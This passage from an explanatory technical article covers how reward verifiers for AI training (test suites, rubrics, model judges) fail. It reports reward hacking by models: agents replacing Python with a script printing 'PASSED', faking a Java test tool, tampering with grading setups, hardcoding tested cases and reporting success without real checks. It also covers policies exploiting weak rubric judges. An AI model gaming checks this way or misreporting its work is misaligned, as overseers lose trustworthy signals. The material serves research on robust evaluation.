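CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways, so they rarely agree by chance. The second assumption fails when a description misleads the model in the same way each time. In one exercise, the task is to sort a list according to the "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three correctly added only the first and last values and passed 158. CodeT multiplies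 the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so the wrong group scored 552 and the correct group 474. With one of the weaker models, CodeT ranked a wrong program first on 53 of the 164 exercises even though a correct one was available. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the model misunderstanding the description. More samples wouldn't help with that, because they would mostly repeat the misunderstanding.

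CodeT uses tests to choose a program, and ConVerTest, a method by Taherkhani and colleagues, does the reverse. A model writes test scenarios with the expected results left blank. It then fills in each blank several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common answer. Separately, the model writes several programs and revises each one after asking questions about it. ConVerTest groups the programs much as CodeT does, treats one from the top group as the reference, and discards every test that this program fails.

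The team counted a test as valid if a known correct program passed it. Across three models and two sets of Python problems, 35–70% of tests were valid when the model wrote each test in one go. Majority voting raised the range to 51–77%, and the agreement filter raised it to 84–91%. The filter kept at least 89% of the valid tests.

That is a large improvement, but still not good enough for a reward that requires a program to pass every test. If one test in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a correct program passes a ten-test suite only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). The remaining errors are also hard to find automatically, since the reference program may be wrong.

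Three graduate students classified 100 of the invalid tests. In 28, the model tested for behaviour that was not in the specification, the same mistake that put ticket prices into the Eventbrite rubric. Another 19 called a library function incorrectly, and 12 were based on ambiguous or incomplete descriptions.

### Breaking programs on purpose

A suite of valid tests can still miss most errors. To find out how many it misses, a developer can run it on programs that are known to be wrong. The mutation score is the share of these deliberately broken programs that the suite rejects:

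$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{broken programs rejected}}{\text{broken programs tried}}$$

Tools usually create the broken programs, called mutants, by making small changes to a correct one, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Before a correct program exists, a developer can write mutants by hand, based on likely mistakes. The table lists ten for the interval function. The overlap test uses [1,4], [3,6] and [8,9], the touching test uses [1,3] and [3,5], and both check the properties described above.

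| What the broken program does | Overlap test | Touching test |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | rejects | rejects |
| Returns the input unchanged | rejects | rejects |
| Returns one interval from smallest start to largest end | rejects | accepts |
| Returns only the first merged interval | rejects | accepts |
| Leaves out the last merged interval | rejects | rejects |
| Keeps the smaller end when merging | rejects | rejects |
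| Keeps touching intervals separate | accepts | rejects |
| Merges only if the overlap is at least 1 long | accepts | rejects |
| Drops an interval that starts where the last one ended | accepts | rejects |
| Keeps the later interval's end when merging | accepts | accepts |

The overlap test alone rejects 6 of the 10 mutants, for a mutation score of 0.6. Adding the touching test, which checks the boundary between overlapping and separate intervals, raises the score to 0.9. The last mutant survives because neither input has one interval inside another. Given [1,10] and [2,3], it would return [1,3], so a third test with that input would raise the score to 1.0.

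Even then, the suite has a serious gap because all three inputs list their intervals in order, so a function that doesn't sort its input passes every test. The table doesn't include that mistake, and a mutation score covers only mistakes that someone thought of or a tool happened to make. Random inputs would expose the missing sort almost immediately, which is a good reason to test properties on generated inputs.

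The same method works for graders that check data instead of code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) corrupted the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling or shuffling them, and ran the results through the tasks' own graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to tables that were missing the locations of the optima.

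A high mutation score also doesn't show that the suite accepts good work. A suite that rejects everything would score a perfect 1.0.

### Failing before the fix and passing after it

To show that a test suite accepts correct solutions, developers need at least one. Those who build training tasks for coding agents often get it from the history of real software projects, since a GitHub pull request often contains both a fix and new tests for it. The tests then exist before the policy attempts the task, though a human has already solved it.

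*The Verification Horizon* describes SWE-Universe, a pipeline the Qwen team uses to turn pull requests into tasks. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests and restores the project to its state before the fix. A model then builds a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the old code with the new tests added, and pass once the fix is added too. Otherwise, the model repairs the script and tries again. The first run shows that the tests can detect the problem, and the second shows that at least one solution passes.

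A test script can fail before the fix and pass after it without running the project at all. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes scripts that only search the files for text from the fix. Such a script would reject a correct solution with different wording and accept a broken one that contained the right string. The pipeline therefore includes a detector that rejects these scripts as the model writes them.

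Even a script that runs real tests may not match the instruction. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make the tool read type hints when it draws diagrams. The original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, though the instruction never mentions that name. The tests fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, and pass on the original fix. But they also fail on every correct solution that gives the helper another name or does without one. In the SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the instruction describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

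To find such mismatches, the Qwen team built a judge that can open the project's files, run commands and read the tests. It decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The team compared its verdicts with human labels. In the version that also saw worked examples and the original fix, the results were:

| Judgement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
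| The instruction is clear | 100% | 83.1% |
| The tests match the instruction | 75.9% | 87.2% |

Recall is the share of actual positives that the judge finds, and precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right. Showing the judge the original fix raised recall from 78.7% to 87.2%, but lowered precision from 78.7% to 75.9%. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approves on this point after seeing the fix still have mismatched tests. Perhaps the judge is more likely to accept tests when it has seen the code they were written for.

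The judge is still useful as a filter. Poor-quality tasks were much more common among the tasks the policy never solved than among those it usually solved. A developer who kept the unsolved tasks in training on the assumption that they were just hard would be keeping many that no correct solution could pass.

### How often deployed suites are wrong

Auditors have found many errors even in the most widely used suites, which have had far more scrutiny than most training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from Python projects, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation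 details, as in the pylint example, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy example.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model was failing, and flawed tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means that 16% of the benchmark would be flawed even if every task outside the audit were sound.

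OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. The company's automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

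Both audits found mostly false negatives, partly because of how auditors look for problems. When a correct solution fails, there is a recorded failure to investigate, but a wrong solution that passes looks like a success. Rajan therefore searched for false positives directly by asking a model to write patches (sets of code changes) that would pass the tests without solving the task. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original fix on further inputs and compared the results.

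On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the original fix in 22.4% of tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8%. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but the supposed exploits on three tasks were actually the correct fix. These rates measure what a capable attacker can find after seeing the first 30 lines of the original fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs described in the bug report, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks came from two projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

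Weak suites can also affect training without anyone attacking them. Rajan examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train a coding agent because the solutions passed their tests. In 19.4% of cases, the solution gave a different result from the correct fix on an input or situation that the task described. A model reviewing these differences judged 6.9% of all the solutions to be wrong, and two further model reviews put the range at 6.4–10.5%. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would.

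### What it takes to repair a suite

Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI tried to fix SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks because it includes many routine repairs. In 247 tasks, the main defect was in the grading setup or the software environment, such as a script that ran an entire project's tests and could run out of memory. In another 141 tasks, the tests required something the instruction didn't state.

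The instruction had to state every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, but not how to implement it. When a test itself was wrong, the engineers generally discarded the task instead of rewriting the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then wrote a solution from the revised instruction alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

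This blind re-implementation is the most direct check in any of these projects that the tests match the instruction. In the fail-before, pass-after check, the same person often wrote both the solution and the tests, so the two can share assumptions that aren't in the instruction. An engineer who re-implements the solution blind can't share those assumptions. But this check takes a lot of time. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on their review, and a training set may have thousands of times as many tasks as they reviewed.

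It also doesn't find tests that are too weak, since a correct solution passes those. Dan and colleagues classified only 34 tasks, about 5%, as having insufficient tests. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to block untrusted arguments but rejected only the two used in the tests. Rajan's attacker made one attempt with the tests visible and one without, so an agent that can't see the tests might find fewer of these shortcuts. Still, engineers who read the tests apparently missed many gaps that the attacker found by writing wrong programs, much as RubricArmor's attacker found gaps in rubrics.

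Models can write extra tests to close such gaps, but those tests need checking too. When Rajan asked a model for tests that would block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the original, correct fix. A second model judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Only half of the positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were right. Once there is a correct solution and a wrong one, running each new test on both takes little compute and is far more reliable than asking a model to judge the test.

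### Fixing the suite before a long run

These errors matter more the longer an agent runs, because it keeps testing its code and building on whatever passes. If it also decides what counts as passing, it can spend hours extending a misreading of the request. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests with two to four hours allowed per request. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every request in a chain in 18.5% of attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

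*TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the agent write tests first, then the code, and revise either one when a test fails. This is sensible for drafting, since many model-written tests are wrong and forcing the code to pass them would introduce bugs. But the tests would be useless as a source of reward, because the agent could pass any test by changing it. The agent can still use its own tests while it works, provided the developer grades the result with a separate suite, written before the run, that the agent can't change. If that suite has errors, its maintainers can fix them between runs and regrade every solution.

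For work on this scale, the best answer to the oracle problem is often a test suite or program that already exists. Zeng and colleagues took each instruction and its tests from the same source where they could. One project builds an interpreter for the Lua programming language and upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5, so the official test suite for each version supplies the expected results. For a database, the tests compare its answers with those of SQLite, an established database. When an agent moves an old application to newer software, the tests replay recordings of how the original behaved. The tests check almost everything from outside, through commands or file formats, so an agent can organise its code and name its helper functions however it likes.

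Making the test files read-only isn't enough to protect such a suite. SWE-bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without changing any source code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment and runs the tests there. Zeng and colleagues also grade in a separate environment, but they still found an attack that worked against an early version of one grader. The agent's code included a fake copy of a Java testing tool that reported every test as passed. They fixed this by making the grader load its own copy first.

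Interference can also be accidental. In 44 runs on SWE-bench Pro, agents edited the tests' expected-output files, which prevented the hidden tests from being installed. The Qwen team's automated review found signs of tampering with the grading setup in 8.25% of its agent's runs, even though the team had already hardened the environment. Those runs passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, possibly because the agent tried tampering more often when it was stuck.

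Hiding part of the suite prevents a different shortcut, in which an agent that can see every test writes code that handles only those cases, as in the patch with the table of 16 queries. One of Zeng and colleagues' projects asks the agent to speed up encryption code. A solution that returned stored answers for repeated inputs appeared to run one function 194 times faster, while a reference solution without this shortcut was 38 times faster. The graders now change the inputs on every timed call, so stored answers no longer help.

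If all the tests were hidden, agents would again fail because they couldn't guess what a test required, as in the pylint problem. Many steps in *Multi-step SWE* therefore include public checks that let the agent confirm it has understood the request, while most of the grading uses other cases. For the interval function, a developer could publish the properties, the overlap example and the touching example, then grade on random inputs drawn after the agent has finished, so that the agent knows exactly what a correct answer looks like but has no list of answers to copy.

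## Can a model judge work that neither a rubric nor a test captures?

Rubrics and test suites work when someone can specify in advance what a good output contains or does. But a mathematical proof in ordinary language can fail at any line for a reason nobody anticipated, and a web page can contain all the right code and still be unpleasant to use. In these cases, developers can have a model judge the output and decide what to look for after seeing it. How well this works depends largely on whether there is a way to catch the judge's mistakes without relying on the judge itself.

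### Checking proofs without a reference solution

An answer key isn't enough to grade a proof, because invalid steps can still lead to the right conclusion. Models trained only on final answers also judge proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained a verifier to grade proofs without a reference solution.

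The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The verifier writes an analysis of the proof's faults and then gives its own score $s'$. Its reward depends on how close that is to the expert's score $s$:

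$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward doesn't check whether the faults the verifier reports are real, so a verifier that correctly gives a proof a 0 earns full reward even if it invented the fault. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on analyses that experts had rated, to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Training then multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault lowers the reward even when the score is right.

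With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so some of the increase could come from analyses that get higher ratings without being better. Expert ratings of the same analyses would have been a better measure.

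The model that writes the proofs had a similar problem. When the team prompted it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore puts a weight of 0.76 on the verifier's score for the proof and 0.24 on the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward if the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

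| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw raises the writer's reward when the verifier has also found it. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a writer that admits it receives at most 0.76, while one that calls the proof correct can receive 1.00. The reward therefore encourages agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

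As the proof writer improves, its errors get harder to find and expert grading gets slower. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times and the majority decides. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are dropped or passed to an expert. The procedure assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. They report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

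For the hardest contests, the final model wrote 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from China's 2024 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works, although it covers only 24 problems.

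The comparison with other companies' models is less convincing. On 91 further problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

### Challenging one claim at a time

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's work between a critic model and a separate validator. The critic identifies the point in an output that is most likely to be wrong, and the validator checks only that point. If the point is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator (the policy) gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic and generator train together.

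The reasoning behind this is simple. Let $R(a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so

$$\text{correct}(a) = \min_{c} R(a,c)$$

An output fails if it fails any one criterion, so a critic that always found the criterion the output did worst on would give the same verdict as a complete check. A real critic sometimes picks a criterion the output meets and misses an error elsewhere, and the generator then gets a reward for a flawed output.

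The main experiment used short biographies. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 factual claims. An earlier method, FactTune-FS, checks every claim against Wikipedia, while RLAC's critic makes only four proposals per biography. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. ArmoRM is a reward model that rates the whole text without checking any facts.

| Training method | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks during training |
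|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than FactTune-FS and used 5.7 times fewer checks. For four-sentence biographies it used 4.4 times fewer, so the reduction grows with the length of the text. However, RLAC's biographies contained slightly fewer correct claims. The same fact-checking tool supplied the training reward and measured the results, which may exaggerate the improvement over the untrained model. This applies to both methods, so the comparison between them is fair.

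Training made the critic much more selective. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed the correct claim that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead picked out the false claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, when she had led it in a church hall in New York.

The validator matters even more than the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the smaller Qwen3-4B was less accurate after training than before (0.607 against 0.619). The critic could earn easy rewards by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the biography, so the validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cited.

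The team also tried freezing the critic while the generator continued to train. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the full method (0.825 against 0.817), but the number of correct claims per biography fell to 17.8, from 19.6 before training. The generator had learned to make fewer claims, which left fewer for the critic to challenge. When the critic kept training too, the number of correct claims rose to 21.6.

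For programming tasks, the critic proposes a test input, and the validator runs it on both the generator's program and a reference solution. RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on several coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the dataset's full test suites raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for the full suites, though tests like these take little compute. The larger weakness is that a model wrote the reference solutions. If a reference solution is based on the same misreading of the task as the generator's program, the validator will accept the wrong program. Reference solutions from GPT-4o gave almost the same average (56.5), so the gain at least doesn't depend on references from the generator's own model family.

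Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to other open-ended work, including stories. That seems doubtful, because a critic can identify the weakest scene in a story, but a validator has no source to check that judgment against.

### Judging a product by using it

A model judging software can check its impressions by running the software. *The Verification Horizon* describes two judges that do this, one for web pages and one for whole projects.

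The Qwen team began with a static judge, which reads a page's source code and screenshots and scores about 26 checklist items per task. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. However, its reported agreement with people on 15,698 individual comparisons was only 34–41%. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but low agreement is still a concern for training, which depends on ranking attempts at the same prompt.

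The interactive judge works in three steps. A planner model takes the checklist and a description of the page and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key. A program then carries out these actions in a live browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages. Finally, a judge model scores the checklist using frames from the recording and the source code.

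The team chose a fixed list of clicks because an agent that decides each click after seeing the last result costs more to run, and its mistakes accumulate. But the list can't adapt. If an unexpected pop-up covers the page after the second click, the remaining clicks may test nothing.

When the team trained policies against static judges, the policies learned to write longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team attributes this to rewarding how the page behaves rather than its code. That is probably most of the reason, but the interactive judge also reads the source code, so a policy could still learn to inflate its score through the code.

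The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus produced four pages for each task, and the team fine-tuned the model on those the judge preferred. The model's score on the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human evaluation is the stronger evidence. But the team does not report results from fine-tuning on randomly chosen pages, so it's unclear how much of the six-point gain in the human score came from the judge.

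The judge's scores are also noisy. When the judge scored the same recordings five times, a model's overall rating varied by up to 26 points, while the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the team's own model was only about 40. These ratings average over 300 tasks, so the score for a single page, which is what training uses, must be much noisier.

For whole projects, the team built an agent that turns a specification into a checklist, inspects the code, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The early versions made some basic mistakes:

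- They read the code without running it, and so passed plausible code that didn't work.
- They tested single functions and missed that the project as a whole couldn't start.
- They fixed bugs in the code before grading it.
- They ran the tests that the policy had written instead of writing new ones.
- They made excuses for failures, for example by arguing that the policy's different behaviour was acceptable.

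The team added instructions against each mistake and measured how often the agent's choice among up to four versions of a project also did best on the original test suite. The rate rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. When the team added still more detailed rules and prohibitions, it fell back to 59.6%, apparently because the model couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

The agent was only moderately useful for choosing training data. A smaller model scored 11.41 before training, 23.52 after training on 9,139 projects that the agent had approved, and 21.61 after training on the same number of randomly chosen projects. Training on all 19,050 projects, unfiltered, gave the best score, 24.75, but needed more computation. The 1.9-point gap between approved and random projects may be partly noise, since the score during the full-set run went from 23.14 to 21.15 and then to 24.75 at successive checkpoints.

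### Reading users' reactions

Users know what they wanted and usually find out whether they got it. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. The model Qwen-Plus labelled the user's message in each of the 535,737 rounds as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to what the assistant had just done. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

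Users rarely praise an assistant that does its job and instead ask for the next thing. The labelling instructions sensibly rule out treating this as approval, but neutral rounds therefore include both good work and work whose faults nobody had noticed yet. Negative reactions are much clearer. The model was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels, compared with 18.7% of its neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the request and 21.1% were about misunderstanding it.

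The complaints were useful for training. The team compared ordinary fine-tuning on all the conversations with a method that also makes responses less likely if users rejected them and more likely if users approved of them. The score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. Both benchmarks use tests that played no part in the labelling, so these gains are better evidence than a higher score from the labelling model would be. Removing the rejected responses instead made the model worse, probably because a response can contain a lot of good work and one mistake.

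A model decides what each user meant, so the verdicts are still less direct than the phrase "user as verifier" suggests. As evidence that the labels are reliable, the team reports that the model labeled 60.8% of rounds negative in failed conversations, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same model decided which conversations had failed, so the difference mainly shows that the model was consistent.

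User feedback also misses anything the user can't see or hasn't tried. An engineer will complain about a missing delete button but may not notice a security hole until months later. Some positive reactions come too early to be evidence about the result. In one of the team's examples, the model labelled a user's reply of "do it" as positive because the user had accepted a plan, but nobody yet knew whether the plan would work. These users were professional engineers. People who can't read code would probably miss more faults, and their complaints would be less specific.

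### When the judge is no better than the policy

In several of these cases, the judge was no more capable than the model it judged. DeepSeek's final model both wrote and verified the proofs. RLAC's critic and generator started as copies of the same model. The Qwen team used a single model to write whole projects and to choose among them.

A simple calculation shows how much such a judge can contribute. Suppose a policy answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A judge with the same error rate answers them too, and rejects the policy's answer whenever the two disagree. If their errors are independent, the expected result is:

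| | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is right (90) | 81 | 9 |
| Policy is wrong (10) | 1 | 9 |

This judge works quite well as a filter, because only 1 of the 82 answers it accepted is wrong. But half of its rejections are mistakes, so a developer can't tell from a rejection alone which model erred.

The judge is also of limited help in measuring how good the policy is. A developer can have experts grade a random sample and use the judge's verdicts on many more answers to make the estimate more precise. The share of expert grades this saves is the squared correlation between the judge's rejections and the policy's real errors. If both models have the error rate $e$, and their errors are independent, that share is

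$$\rho^2 = \frac{(1-2e)^2}{2\,(1-2e+2e^2)}$$

In this setting, an equally able judge reduces the number of expert grades needed by 39% when the error rate is 10%. The reduction approaches 50% as errors become rarer but never reaches it, even if the judge's verdicts are free.

The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic for two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions will agree with more of its wrong answers. Asking the judge repeatedly helps only with errors it sometimes catches. A verifier that notices a certain flaw 5% of the time will miss it in all 64 analyses only about 4% of the time ($0.95^{64}$). If it can't recognise the flaw at all, 64 analyses are no better than one. DeepSeek's automatic grading could make such a blind spot permanent, because a proof in which the verifier finds no fault gets a score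 of 1 and becomes training data for the next verifier.

DeepSeek's results show that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can still be very useful when faults are easier to recognise than to avoid. But that judge was trained on expert grades, and the proof writer, without training in verification, was unreliable at assessing its own proofs. The other judges had outside help: Wikipedia for the biographies, a browser for the web pages, and users' replies for the coding assistant.

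In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that outside evidence mattered when a judge scored unfinished coding runs. They trained a coding agent on runs stopped partway, and the judge scored each one against a rubric. In early experiments, rubrics from a relatively weak model gave only weak guidance and couldn't match training on test results. The team then had a stronger model write the rubrics after seeing which earlier runs had passed the tests. An agent trained this way solved 51.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete runs and their test results.

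That is a good result for a judge, but it doesn't show that the judge could work without the tests, because the rubrics were built from them. Even with this help, the rubric and the tests agreed on which of two runs was better only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some disagreement is unavoidable because an unfinished run can still succeed or fail.

Yao and colleagues also used a judge to steer an agent towards its most promising attempts, with advice drawn from past runs on other tasks. With the model Nemotron 3 Ultra and eight attempts per task, choosing an attempt at random solved 58.6% of tasks, and always choosing the best one would have solved 76.2%. Their judge solved 67.6%, which is about half of the possible improvement over random choice.

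## How do models game rubrics and tests in training, and what does it cost?

Most of the error rates given so far come from grading outputs of policies that had never trained against the verifier. Once training starts, the kinds of output that fool the verifier become more common, so its accuracy at the start of a run is a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

### One policy, two judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026) measures how much models game rubrics in training. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. The team trained the model twice in each domain and changed only the judge. One run used GPT-4o mini, and the other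 used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model that is much more expensive to run.

Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Their verdicts did not affect the training reward. The panel's score counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is. Since the answers, rubrics and scoring formula are identical, any gap between the training reward and the panel's score comes from how the judges applied the criteria.

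On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. It credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of all medical judgements and 19.8% of all science judgements. The answers met only about 25% of the medical criteria and 30% of the science criteria, by weight, so the false-positive rates, as shares of the criteria that the answers failed, were roughly 14% and 28%.

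### New credit that the panel rejects

A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, so a rising reward doesn't distinguish the two. Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous checkpoint, and calculated what share of that new credit the panel unanimously rejected:

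$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)}J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the judge newly credited the criterion at checkpoint $t$, and $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel models rejected it. The sums run over all the criteria of 300 test prompts in each domain.

| Judge and domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
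|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run, training against GPT-4o mini, a weak judge, improved the policy at first, but later the reward mostly reflected the judge's mistakes. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of the run, then slipped to 0.36 while the training reward kept rising. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the answers hadn't done, according to all three panel models.

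The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of gaming than the rate itself. The policy had barely begun to adapt at the first checkpoint, so the initial 39% mostly reflects the judge's ordinary errors. But the rate could also rise without more gaming, because once real improvement runs out, mistaken credit makes up a larger share of new credit even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. A later study, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), avoids this problem with a simpler measure. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether the credit is new or old. In the Scale AI runs, the growing gap between the judge's reward and the panel's score suggests that mistaken credit did accumulate.

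The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score of the policy trained against GPT-4o mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, though its scores give 19%. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge for both training and testing, which left open whether their policies had only learned to score well with that judge. By GPT-4.1's scores, training against GPT-4o mini did improve the model here, but stopping earlier would have improved it more.

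Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. When the team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, so they learned to meet more of the rubric criteria, but the mistaken share of their new credit grew just as fast.

It is less clear how much of the 15–28% under the strong judge is gaming. The team compared all the judges with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using an agreement score that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the individual panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel may well be wrong. The team describes its exploitation rates as lower bounds because it counts only unanimous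 rejections, but that argument is more convincing for GPT-4o mini, which scored 76.3 and 74.5 against the experts. With the strong judge, a flat rate of disagreement could reflect ordinary differences in judgment rather than gaming.

### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

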